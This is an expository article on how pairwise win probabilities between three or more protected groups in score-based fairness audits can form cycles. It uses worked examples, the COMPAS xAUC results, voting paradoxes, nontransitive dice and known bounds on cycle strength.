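# Cycles of advantage among three or more protected groups in pairwise fairness comparisons

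## How scores are compared between two groups

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use numerical scores to rank people, for example by how likely they are to repay a loan or how urgently they need treatment. A fairness audit of such a score checks whether it favours some protected groups over others. A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as race, sex or age, on which unequal treatment is a concern. One way to compare groups is to take two at a time and measure how often a random member of one outscores a random member of the other. With three or more groups, the results can form a cycle in which group A is ahead of group B, B is ahead of C and C is ahead of A, so none of the three is the most advantaged. The meaning of a cycle depends on what each two-group comparison measures.

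### What a single threshold misses

The simplest audit looks only at decisions, not at the scores behind them. If a lender approves everyone whose score is above a threshold, the auditor compares selection rates, the share of each group that passes. Most early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with such yes-or-no decisions. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, object that people use scores for much more. Lenders also set interest rates by predicted risk, criminal justice agencies match the amount of support an offender gets to the risk of reoffending, and cities use risk rankings to decide which pipes or buildings to inspect first. In all these uses, the order of the scores matters even far from any single cut-off.

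Comparing selection rates at a single threshold can miss differences in scores between two groups. Suppose that half of group P and half of group Q pass a lender's threshold, but every approved member of P scores above every approved member of Q, and every rejected member of P scores above every rejected member of Q. The selection rates are equal, yet a random member of P outscores a random member of Q three times in four. If higher scores earn lower interest rates, every borrower from Q also pays a higher rate than every borrower from P.

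The result can also depend on the threshold. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small made-up example. Group a has three members, with scores 0.61, 0.71 and 0.72. Group b has five, with scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.65, two of the three members of a pass (67%) and three of the five members of b pass (60%), so a does better. At 0.75, nobody in a passes and 40% of b does, so b does better.

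### Counting pairs

Comparing the whole rankings removes the need to pick a threshold. Draw one person at random from group A and one from group B, and see who scores higher. The *win probability* of A against B is the chance that the person from A does, with a tie counting as half:

$$W(A,B) = \Pr[S_A > S_B] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[S_A = S_B]$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two people's scores. The *signed gap* is the chance that A outscores B minus the chance that B outscores A:

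$$G(A,B) = \Pr[S_A > S_B] - \Pr[S_B > S_A] = 2W(A,B) - 1$$

The signed gap $G(A,B)$ runs from −1, when everyone in A scores below everyone in B, to 1, when everyone in A scores above everyone in B. Swapping the groups flips its sign. The *pairwise gap* is its absolute value, $|G(A,B)|$.

Groups a and b form 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. In group a, the score 0.61 is higher than two scores in b (0.5 and 0.6), and 0.71 and 0.72 are each higher than three (0.5, 0.6 and 0.7). So a wins 8 pairs and b wins 7, which is the closest possible split of 15 pairs without ties. The win probability of a against b is 8/15, or about 0.533, and the signed gap is 1/15, or about 0.067.

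The average scores give the opposite order, with b at 0.70 and a at 0.68. The two results are compatible because counting pairs uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every score would change both averages but not the result of any of the fifteen pairs. *A Nonparametric Index of Stratification* (Zhou, 2012) makes the same distinction with two imaginary populations. In one, men earn \$32,000 on average and women \$30,000, but the two ranges barely overlap, so almost any man earns more than almost any woman. In the other, the averages are further apart, at \$40,000 and \$30,000, but incomes vary so much within each sex that it is hard to guess whether a given man earns more than a given woman. The pairwise gap is therefore larger in the first population, despite the smaller difference in average income. The pairwise gap seems the right measure for a waiting list, where only the order counts,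 but it omits relevant information when the size of the scores matters in itself.

### Bringing in outcomes

Cui and colleagues use three measures of disparity between two groups. The first, unsupervised ranking fairness (URF), is the pairwise gap. The name is a little misleading, since a URF of 0 is fair and higher values are less fair. "Unsupervised" means that the calculation ignores actual outcomes, such as who repaid, fell ill or reoffended.

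An obvious objection to URF is that it ignores outcomes. If members of one group repay more often, an accurate score will usually put that group higher, and URF will count the difference as a disparity. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice between ignoring outcomes and using them with a system that ranks restaurants for students who want cheap food. The unsupervised standard requires French restaurants to rank above Mexican ones as often as the reverse. The supervised standard requires cheap French restaurants to rank above expensive Mexican ones as often as cheap Mexican restaurants rank above expensive French ones. Narasimhan and colleagues still see a use for ignoring outcomes when the groups are too different to compare on merit, or when the people who supplied the ratings could not judge across groups. It may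 also be useful when the outcome data contain the bias that concerns the auditor.

The supervised measures build on the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. People who had the outcome that the score predicts are called positives, and the rest are called negatives. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A score that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1, and a score that orders people at random has an AUC of 0.5.

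Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUC, or xAUC, takes the positive from one group and the negative from the other:

$$\text{xAUC}(a,b) = \Pr[S_1^a > S_0^b]$$

The xAUC disparity is xAUC(a,b) minus xAUC(b,a). Kallus and Zhou keep its sign, while Cui and colleagues take its absolute value. xAUC(a,b) compares a's positives with b's negatives, and xAUC(b,a) compares b's positives with a's negatives. Because the two xAUCs involve different people, they need not add up to 1, as the two win probabilities of a pair of groups always do. Both can be well above one half, so a disparity shows up only when they are compared.

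The third measure, pairwise ranking fairness (PRF), sets each group's positives against all the negatives, whatever their group:

$$\text{PRF}(a) = \Pr[S_1^a > S_0]$$

The disparity is the difference between PRF(a) and PRF(b). PRF comes from Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, who devised it for a recommender system at Google. There the things to rank were items, a click made an item positive, and the comparison held fixed how much users engaged with the item after clicking. Cui and colleagues drop that last condition. They also show that PRF is a weighted average:

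$$\text{PRF}(a) = \frac{n_0^b}{n_0}\,\text{xAUC}(a,b) + \frac{n_0^a}{n_0}\,\text{AUC}(a)$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of negatives, $n_0^a$ and $n_0^b$ are the numbers of negatives in groups a and b, and AUC(a) is the AUC within group a alone.

The averaging can hide how items from one group rank against items from the other, as Beutel and colleagues showed with three items from group A and three from group B. In one case the system orders them A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In another the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both times the clicked item is fourth and ranks above two of the five others. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks below all three, a difference that shows only when cross-group pairs are scored separately.

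### The COMPAS result

Kallus and Zhou's main example, from 2019, uses records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had already accused the tool of bias because its error rates differed by race. The company behind it, then called Northpointe, had answered in part that the AUC was similar within each racial group.

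Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the COMPAS data, in place of the tool's coarse one-to-ten scores. The positive outcome in their analysis is the good one: a positive is a defendant who did not reoffend within two years, and a negative is one who reoffended violently. A high score therefore helps the defendant. Their results, on data held back from training, were these:

| Chance that a positive outscores... | Black positives | White positives |
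|---|---|---|
| a negative of the same group (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| a negative of the other group (xAUC) | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| any negative (PRF) | 0.698 | 0.781 |

In the first row, the score works slightly better for Black defendants, but in the second row it works better for white defendants. White defendants who did not reoffend outscored Black defendants who reoffended violently in 81% of pairs, while Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white defendants who reoffended violently in only 60%.

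Both rows can be true. If the same amount is subtracted from every Black defendant's score, the order among Black defendants stays the same, so the within-group AUC does not change, but every comparison with a white defendant gets worse. Within-group AUC does not detect this kind of shift, so it is a poor defence against a charge of bias between groups.

The disparity in the PRF row is much smaller, 0.083 against 0.209, because the PRF is a weighted average. The published figures imply that roughly seven in ten of the negatives were Black, so the PRF for Black positives mostly reflects comparisons within their own group, where the score does fairly well. The poor cross-group figure gets less than a third of the weight.

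The xAUC disparity is far too large to be sampling noise, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.018 on the two figures. It also doesn't seem to be specific to logistic regression, since RankBoost, a quite different ranking method, gave 0.599 and 0.827. Kallus and Zhou also tried heart-disease data from the Framingham study, where the within-group AUC was 0.768 for both women and everyone else. The cross-group figures still differed, at 0.737 for women with heart disease and 0.795 for others with it, though this gap is less certain given standard errors of 0.020 and 0.013.

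Kallus and Zhou note that when the groups reoffend at different rates, calling the COMPAS disparity an injustice requires the moral assumption that a random non-reoffender from either group ought to face a similar risk of being ranked too low. Many people would accept this assumption, but it cannot be derived from the xAUC.

### An older statistic

The unsupervised version of this comparison is much older than machine learning. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, proposed a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, equivalent to one Frank Wilcoxon had published in 1945. Their statistic, U, counts the pairs in which a member of one sample exceeds a member of the other. If the distributions are the same, U should be about half the number of pairs (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *U test*). Dividing U by the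 number of pairs gives the win probability. For a and b, U is 8, compared with the 7.5 expected if the distributions were the same.

In the 1970s, researchers moved from testing to measuring inequality. *Evaluating ordinal inequalities between groups* (Cuhadaroglu, 2022) reports that Joseph Gastwirth suggested in 1975 using the win probability to measure the difference in earnings between men and women. A year later, the sociologist Stanley Lieberson proposed the net difference index, which is identical to the signed gap. It is the chance that a random member of one group holds a better position than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse.

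Cuhadaroglu also gives a reason to prefer this index to others. It is the only continuous, non-constant measure, up to a scaling factor, that has three properties. Swapping the groups flips its sign. Merging two neighbouring positions does not change it if the ratio of the groups is the same in both. And if a group consists of subgroups, the group's gap is the average of the subgroups' gaps, weighted by size.

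The last of these is the most demanding, and one of Cuhadaroglu's examples shows how it works. Women and men occupy three ranked positions, and 80% of the women are local and 20% immigrant. Calculated from the given shares, the signed gap against men is +0.22 for local women and −0.39 for immigrant women. The weighted average is about +0.10, which is the signed gap for women as a whole. Women are therefore slightly ahead of men overall, even though a fifth of them are well behind. Without the signs, the weighted average would be about 0.25 instead of 0.10, so an auditor who reports only the size of each gap cannot combine the subgroups' gaps to get the gap for the whole group.

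In this index, a win near the bottom of the ranking counts as much as a win near the top, a limitation Cuhadaroglu also points out. A group's lead among low scorers can therefore offset its absence among high scorers. Group a, for example, leads b overall even though b has the two highest scores.

### When one group is ahead

Group A is *ahead of* group B when its win probability against B is above one half or, equivalently, when the signed gap is positive. A *dominant group* is one that is ahead of every other group. Cui and colleagues define an advantaged group this way.

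With two groups there is only one comparison. The two win probabilities add up to 1, so one group is dominant unless both probabilities equal one half. Zhou notes that the signed gap is zero only when the two groups have the same average rank in a joint list of their scores. Otherwise, the group with the higher average rank is ahead. When the eight scores of a and b are ranked together from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest), group a holds ranks 3, 5 and 6, an average of 4.67, and group b holds 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8, an average of 4.4, so a is ahead.

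A comparison is *transitive* if A ahead of B and B ahead of C always imply A ahead of C. Comparing people by height is transitive, and so is comparing groups by average score. Transitivity isn't an issue with two groups, but three groups require three comparisons, each using a different pair of score lists. The definition of "ahead of" doesn't guarantee that these comparisons fit a single order, so they may form a cycle in which A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A.

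## How three groups can each be ahead of one and behind another

Group a is ahead of group b by eight pairs to seven. Cui and colleagues add a third group, c, whose three members score 0.68, 0.69 and 0.79, and the three groups form a cycle.

Group b is ahead of c because it wins 8 of their 15 pairs. Its scores of 0.5 and 0.6 beat none of c's scores, 0.7 beats 0.68 and 0.69, and 0.8 and 0.9 each beat all three. Since a is ahead of b, a would also be ahead of c if the comparison were transitive. But c's 0.68 and 0.69 each beat a's 0.61, and its 0.79 beats all three of a's scores, so c wins 5 of the 9 pairs and is ahead of a.

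| Comparison | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Win probability | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 8 | 7 | 8/15 (0.533) | 1/15 (0.067) |
| b against c | 8 | 7 | 8/15 (0.533) | 1/15 (0.067) |
| c against a | 5 | 4 | 5/9 (0.556) | 1/9 (0.111) |

Each group is ahead of one rival and behind the other, so there is no dominant group. (The appendix that presents the example describes each group as having three samples, although it lists five scores for b. The win probabilities it gives are correct for five.)

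Each of the three margins is a single pair, so a small change can break the cycle. If b's middle member scored 0.715 instead of 0.7, b would beat a by eight pairs to seven, stay ahead of c, and become the dominant group. Cui and colleagues need only one example to prove that a dominant group may not exist, but this example is not evidence that cycles are common or large.

### Which group looks best

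An auditor who wanted to name the most advantaged group could try something simpler than counting pairs. The results depend on what the auditor picks:

| Summary | a | b | c | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | c, b, a |
| Median score | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | a, b, c |
| Share scoring at least 0.65 | 67% | 60% | 100% | c, a, b |
| Share scoring at least 0.70 | 67% | 60% | 33% | a, b, c |
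| Share scoring at least 0.75 | 0% | 40% | 33% | b, c, a |

Each group comes first in at least one row of the last column, and the mean and the median give opposite orders. Still, no row contains a cycle, because each row gives every group one number, and numbers can always be put in order. Demler and Demler (2023) make the same point about average outcomes in clinical trials in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*.

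The orders in the last three rows are rotations of one another. Moving the first group in "a, b, c" to the end gives "b, c, a", and doing the same again gives "c, a, b". Voters rank candidates in these same three orders in a famous problem in voting theory. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that a majority can have cyclic preferences even when no individual voter does. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a third of the voters prefer x to y to z, a third prefer y to z to x, and a third prefer z to x to y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. There is no "Condorcet winner", a candidate who at least ties with every other in a two-way contest. A dominant group is like a Condorcet winner, except that it has to beat every other group outright.

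Comparing the groups at a lender's three cut-offs, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, gives a cycle in the same direction as the one in the pair counts. Group a is ahead of b at 0.65 and 0.70, b is ahead of c at 0.70 and 0.75, and c is ahead of a at 0.65 and 0.75, so each lead holds at a majority of the cut-offs.

At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 where the three selection rates all differ, their order is one of these rotations. The order is c, a, b from just above 0.61 up to 0.68; a, b, c between 0.69 and 0.71; and b, c, a between 0.72 and 0.79.

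The analogy with voting has a limit, because one voter ranks all the candidates, while an auditor comparing groups draws a separate person from each, independently of the others. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) restates the paradox in terms of random variables. If each candidate's score is how high a randomly chosen voter ranks that candidate, the probability that one candidate's score exceeds another's is the share of voters who prefer the first. These scores depend on each other because they come from the same voter, and with three candidates all three majorities in a cycle can reach two thirds. The auditor's independent draws can still produce cycles, but for three groups the smallest of the three win probabilities can't exceed about 0.618.

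### A yardstick that changes with the opponent

Thresholds are also hidden inside the win probability itself. Fix one member of group B, with score t, and ask what share of group A scores higher. This is A's selection rate if a lender set the threshold at t. Repeating this for every member of B and averaging the results gives the win probability of A against B:

$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{t \in B} R_A(t), \qquad R_A(t) = \Pr[S_A > t] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[S_A = t]$$

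Here $n_B$ is the number of people in B, and $R_A(t)$ is A's selection rate at threshold t, where a score exactly at the threshold counts as half. Demler and Demler write the same relationship as an integral for continuous scores. Kallus and Zhou also build the xAUC this way, as the area under a curve that plots the share of one group's positives above a threshold against the share of the other group's negatives above it.

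With b's five scores as thresholds, a's selection rates are 100%, 100%, 67%, 0% and 0%. Their average is 53.3%, or 8/15, the same fraction we get by counting pairs.

A group's selection rate, averaged over thresholds drawn from its own scores, is 50%, because two random members of the same group are equally likely to outscore each other. So "a is ahead of b" means that, at thresholds drawn from b's scores, members of a pass more often on average than members of b do, which is more than 50% of the time. Each threshold, unlike a ballot, counts by the size of the difference in selection rates, not just by which group has the higher rate.

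The same calculation works for all three groups against each set of thresholds:

| Thresholds drawn from | Average rate, a | Average rate, b | Average rate, c | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's scores | 50.0% | 46.7% | 55.6% | c, a, b |
| b's scores | 53.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% | a, b, c |
| c's scores | 44.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% | b, c, a |

The rows again follow the pattern of Condorcet's three ballots, this time without anyone choosing the thresholds. Each row ranks the three groups consistently, and the cycle arises only when the comparisons draw on more than one row.

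Group a can be ahead of b, and b ahead of c, without a being ahead of c. The inference that a is ahead of c does hold in the middle row, where the thresholds are drawn from b's scores and a's members pass 53.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for c's. But a direct comparison of a with c uses the top or bottom row, not b's scores. Those two rows must agree about which of a and c is ahead, and in both of them it is c.

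The scores show why results against b are a poor guide to how a and c compare with each other. Ordered from lowest to highest, a's scores are 0.61, 0.71 and 0.72, and c's are 0.68, 0.69 and 0.79. Group c leads by 0.07 at both the lowest and highest scores, while group a leads by only 0.02 in the middle. But b has no member between 0.61 and 0.68 or between 0.72 and 0.79, so c's two larger leads win it no extra pairs against b. Group b does have a member at 0.7, between 0.69 and 0.71, so a's small lead gives it one extra win. Group a therefore does better against b than c does, but still loses to c.

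For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score is also an average of its selection rates, taken over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. But these thresholds are the same for every group, whichever group it is compared with, so comparing means can't produce a cycle.

People disagree about whether the changing yardstick is a defect. The blog post *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* argues that it is, using the example of a treatment that helps some patients and harms others, where nobody can tell in advance which. Whether such a treatment is good has to depend on the size of the benefits and harms and on how many patients experience each. A rank-based test leaves this trade-off implicit, and the trade-off shifts depending on which other treatment is in the comparison. On this view, cycles are only the most visible symptom, and more often the result is misleading without producing a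 cycle.

Demler and Demler defend the opposite position. If two trials had the same median survival times but the win probabilities in one formed a cycle, they would take the cycle as a sign that this trial has no clear winner, which the medians alone would not show.

For group fairness, the first argument seems strongest when the size of the scores matters as well as their order. If the score sets an interest rate, the difference between 0.72 and 0.79 matters to borrowers even if no rival's score falls between the two.

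### When the order is safe

Some pairs of groups keep their order whatever the yardstick. Let $F_A(t)$ be the cumulative distribution of group A, the share of its members who score t or lower. Suppose that A's curve never rises above B's:

$$F_A(t) \le F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Then A's selection rate is at least as high as B's at every possible threshold, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. A dominant group need not meet this condition, despite the similar name.

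The averaging formula shows why such a pair is safe. Take any third group C and use its scores as thresholds. A's selection rate is at least B's at each of them, so the same is true of the averages:

$$W(A,C) \ge W(B,C)$$

A does at least as well as B against any opponent. Using B's own scores as thresholds gives $W(A,B) \ge W(B,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The inequality is strict, and A is therefore ahead of B, unless the two distributions are identical.

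Two such groups therefore can't belong to the same three-group cycle. If B is ahead of C, then $W(A,C) \ge W(B,C) > \tfrac{1}{2}$, so A is also ahead of C, but a cycle would need C to be ahead of A. A cycle in the other direction would need B to be ahead of A, which is impossible.

In the three-group example, therefore, every pair of curves crosses. Groups a and c both have higher selection rates than b at 0.65 and lower ones at 0.75. Group c has a higher selection rate than a at 0.65, a lower one at 0.70, and a higher one again at 0.75.

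Crossing curves aren't enough to produce a cycle, though. If b's middle member scores 0.715, all three pairs of curves still cross, but b is ahead of both other groups.

A longer cycle can include a pair of groups whose order is not in doubt. Suppose a fourth group, d, has the scores of a lowered by 0.005, which gives 0.605, 0.705 and 0.715. Group a's selection rate is at least as high as d's at every cutoff, and a wins 6 of their 9 pairs. But d still wins 8 of its 15 pairs against b, so a is ahead of d, d of b, b of c, and c of a. This four-group cycle doesn't undermine a's lead over d, because it arises from the cycle that a, b and c already form without d.

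### Iron bars and dice

The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła published this result in 1959, decades before fairness audits, and applied it to the strength of materials. *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* (Lebedev, 2024) describes the set-up. Three factories make iron bars of the same size and shape, and an engineer tests bars from two factories at a time to see which breaks first. Bars from the first factory may break before those from the second more often than not, those from the second before those from the third, and those from the third before those from the first. The engineer then has no best factory to buy from, even though each bar has a definite strength.

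A numerical example from Demler and Demler, similar to one in the 1959 paper, needs very little arithmetic. Read as bars, it has three factories:

- Every bar from factory Z has strength 3.
- Of the bars from factory X, 60% have strength 4 and 40% have strength 1.
- Of the bars from factory Y, 30% have strength 5 and 70% have strength 2.

A bar from X is stronger than one from Z 60% of the time, and a bar from Z is stronger than one from Y 70% of the time. Yet a bar from Y is stronger than one from X 58% of the time. The Y bar is stronger in the 40% of pairs where the X bar has strength 1, and in another 18% where the Y bar has strength 5 and the X bar has strength 4. The signed gaps are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.16, far wider than in the three-group example.

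The best-known version uses four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron and popularised by Martin Gardner. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, list the faces. Arranged so that each die beats the one below it, and the last beats the first, they are:

| Die | Faces | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| Second | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
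| Third | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| Fourth | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |

Each die in the cycle beats the next with probability 2/3. The first beats the second whenever the first shows a 4. The second beats the third whenever the third shows a 2. The third beats the fourth with any 6 (probability 1/3) or with a 2 against a 1 (also 1/3). The fourth beats the first with any 5 (probability 1/2) or with a 1 against a 0 (1/6). If the faces were the scores of four protected groups, each group would have a signed gap of 1/3 over the next, five times the smallest gap in the three-group example. The first die beats the second despite having the lowest average of the four, and the third loses to the second despite having the highest.

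Cycles can also form among groups with the same average. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) presents, alongside Condorcet's voters, three three-sided dice: (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7). Each die has a mean of 5, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of the 9 possible pairs of faces. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of $\mathbb{Z}^d$* (Kisielewicz, 2026) scores ways of filling four-dimensional space with cubes by how many cubes fit inside a randomly shifted window. Every tiling has the same mean score, but three of them still form a cycle.

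Cycles also occur in real data. Demler and Demler compared survival times in a clinical trial with 25,871 participants and four treatment arms, and found that each arm was ahead of the next, with the last ahead of the first. But the win probabilities were between 0.5001 and 0.5085, so close to even that the gaps could easily be due to chance, and the trial wasn't designed to measure deaths from all causes. When they compared times to a first heart attack in the same trial, most of the gaps were larger, and the four arms had a consistent order.

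### Cycles when outcomes count

Cycles can occur even in comparisons that take outcomes into account, such as the xAUC disparity, which compares one group's positives with the other's negatives. The three-group example is enough to show this.

Suppose that the score carries no information about outcomes within any group. In each group, positives and negatives then have the same distribution of scores, so a random positive from A is no different, as far as the score goes, from a random member of A. Leaving ties aside, xAUC(A,B) becomes the win probability of A against B, and xAUC(B,A) becomes the win probability of B against A. The xAUC disparity is the difference between them, which is the signed gap:

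$$\text{xAUC}(A,B) - \text{xAUC}(B,A) = W(A,B) - W(B,A) = G(A,B)$$

Any cycle in the signed gaps is therefore also a cycle in the xAUC disparities. The example gives such a cycle if each group has two people at each of its scores, one positive and one negative. Groups a, b and c then have six, ten and six members. The xAUC disparity is 1/15 in favour of a over b, 1/15 in favour of b over c, and 1/9 in favour of c over a.

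When a high score brings a benefit, Kallus and Zhou suggest reading a substantial positive disparity between two groups as a sign that the first is advantaged and the second disadvantaged. By this reading, each group in a cycle of three is advantaged in one comparison and disadvantaged in the other.

The cycle survives when the score becomes informative. The score above has an AUC of only 0.5 within each group, so one could object that no one would use it. Raising every positive's score by 0.001 makes it informative. Scores from different groups are always at least 0.01 apart, so no comparison between groups changes, and all three xAUC disparities stay exactly as they were. Within each group, every positive now ranks just above the negative who had the same score, which raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.67 in groups a and c, and to 0.60 in b. These figures are somewhat below the within-group AUCs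 for the COMPAS data but well above chance.

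## What makes a cycle possible, and how large its gaps can be

Many common shapes of score distributions prevent three groups from forming a cycle. When every comparison uses the same people, the strength of a cycle is also limited.

### Scores that can't form a cycle

Yes-or-no decisions never produce a cycle. Suppose that a lender approves a share $p_A$ of group A and a share $p_B$ of group B, and count an approval as a score of 1 and a rejection as 0. A random member of A outscores a random member of B when the first gets a loan and the second doesn't, which has probability $p_A(1-p_B)$. The reverse has probability $p_B(1-p_A)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between the selection rates:

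$$G(A,B) = p_A - p_B, \qquad W(A,B) = \frac{1 + p_A - p_B}{2}$$

The group with the higher selection rate is always ahead, so one number per group settles every comparison.

Three possible scores, such as low, medium and high, aren't enough for a cycle either. If $l$ is the share of a group with the low score and $h$ the share with the high score, the signed gap works out as

$$G(A,B) = (1-l_A)(1-h_B) - (1-l_B)(1-h_A)$$

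Group A is ahead of B exactly when $(1-l_A)/(1-h_A)$ is larger than the same ratio for B, so a single number again ranks the groups. With four possible scores, a cycle can form. Let 60% of group X score 4 and 40% score 1, let 40% of group Y score 4 and 60% score 2, and let everyone in group Z score 3. Then X is ahead of Z with a win probability of 0.60, Z is ahead of Y with 0.60, and Y is ahead of X with 0.52.

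Normally distributed scores (the bell curve) can't form a cycle, even if some groups are much more spread out than others. The difference between two independent normal scores is itself normal, and its mean is the difference between the two group means. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$,

$$W(A,B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. This exceeds one half whenever $\mu_A$ exceeds $\mu_B$. The spreads affect how far ahead a group is, but not which group is ahead.

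The result also holds for some scores that aren't normally distributed, because pairwise comparisons depend only on the order of the scores. For example, a logistic regression computes a weighted sum of facts about a person and converts it into a probability with an increasing function. If the sums are normally distributed in every group, the probabilities can't form a cycle, however skewed their distributions are.

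Demler and Demler prove the same for any symmetric distributions, even of different kinds, such as one normal, one uniform and one logistic. Suppose that A's scores are symmetric around $m_A$ and B's around $m_B$. The difference between a random score from A and one from B is then symmetric around $m_A - m_B$. If $m_A \le m_B$, this difference can't be positive more often than it is negative, so A can't be ahead. A group can therefore be ahead only if its centre is higher, so a cycle would require A's centre to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, which is impossible.

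Skewed distributions also cannot produce a three-group cycle if they all have the same shape and differ only by a shift, as when one group's scores are another's plus 0.05. The group with the larger shift then has at least as high a selection rate at every threshold.

A cycle therefore requires the groups' score distributions to differ in shape, and at least one must be lopsided. In an example with only one lopsided group, everyone in A scores 0.50, B's members score 0.10, 0.45 and 0.80 in equal numbers, and 60% of C score 0.60 while the other 40% score 0.05. A is ahead of B in two thirds of pairs, B is ahead of C in 60%, and C is ahead of A in 60%. A and B are both symmetric, and A has the higher centre. C, the lopsided group, can be ahead of A and behind B because most of its members score slightly above A's, while the rest score below everyone in A and B.

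In the three-group example, group b's scores are symmetric around 0.70. Group a has one low score (0.61) and two just above 0.70. Group c is the mirror image of a, with one high score (0.79) and two just below 0.70. Demler and Demler build a continuous cycle in the same way, from a skewed distribution, its mirror image, and a narrow bell curve halfway between them.

Lopsided distributions don't guarantee a cycle, though. Yes-or-no decisions can't produce a cycle even when a group's outcomes are very lopsided, such as when 90% of its applicants get a loan.

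### The limit for three groups

The iron-bar example, in which Z's bars all have strength 3, X's have 4 or 1 and Y's have 5 or 2, shows why the links of a cycle can't all be strong. Call the share of X's bars with strength 4 $u$, and the share of Y's bars with strength 2 $v$. A bar from X is stronger than one from Z with probability $u$, and a bar from Z is stronger than one from Y with probability $v$. A bar from Y is weaker than one from X only when a 2 meets a 4, which has probability $uv$. The three win probabilities are therefore

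$$u, \qquad v, \qquad 1 - uv$$

Raising $u$ or $v$ strengthens one link and weakens the last. The weakest link is therefore as strong as possible when all three are equal, which means $u = 1 - u^2$. The positive solution is $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618.

No other three groups can do better. Trybuła (1961), in *On the paradox of three random variables*, worked out exactly which sets of three win probabilities can occur together. For cycles, Vuksanovic and Hildebrand reduce the condition to one inequality. Three numbers above one half can be the win probabilities around a cycle if and only if

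$$x + yz \le 1$$

where $x$ is the smallest of the three. Since $y$ and $z$ are at least as large as $x$, this implies $x + x^2 \le 1$, and so $x$ is at most 0.618. In terms of gaps, the smallest pairwise gap in a three-group cycle is at most 0.236.

The smallest win probability in the three-group example is 0.533, well below the limit. Small groups can come close to it. *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* (Rooney, 2025) gives three dice that translate into groups of five, five and four people. Ranked together from 1 (lowest) to 14 (highest), the first group holds ranks 1, 3, 10, 11 and 12, the second holds 2, 4, 5, 13 and 14, and the third holds 6, 7, 8 and 9. The second group is ahead of the first, the third is ahead of the second, and the first is ahead of the third, each in exactly 60% of pairs.

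Requiring all three win probabilities to be equal does not lower the limit of about 0.618. According to Rooney, two mathematicians conjectured that the limit for such dice was 11/18, or about 0.611. A 2024 proof refuted this by showing that every fraction between one half and 0.618 is possible.

The limit applies to the counts in an audit's own data as well as to the wider populations the data come from. If one person is drawn at random from each of three fixed lists, the draws are independent however long the lists are. Ties don't change the limit, because counting a tie as half a win has the same effect as breaking it with a coin toss.

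### Longer cycles

Cycles of four or more groups can be stronger. For $n$ groups, the weakest win probability is at most

$$\pi_n = 1 - \frac{1}{4\cos^2\left(\frac{\pi}{n+2}\right)}$$

| Groups in the cycle | Limit on the weakest win probability | Limit on the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.384 |
| 6 | 0.707 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.464 |
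| No limit on the number | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Trybuła found the limits for $n$ groups in 1965, but only in implicit form. Bogdanov derived an explicit formula in 2010, and Komisarski derived it in 2021 by a more geometric route. Rooney then showed that every fraction above one half and up to the limit can occur as the win probability at every step of a cycle. Efron's four dice, each of which beats the next with probability two thirds, exactly reach the limit for four groups.

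A longer cycle nearly always contains a cycle of three. Suppose A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C in a longer cycle. If C is ahead of A, the three groups form a cycle. If A is ahead of C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and the same step can be repeated. The process can fail only if it reaches a pair that is exactly level. An auditor can find almost any cycle by checking the groups three at a time, and each cycle of three they find has at least one gap of 0.236 or less.

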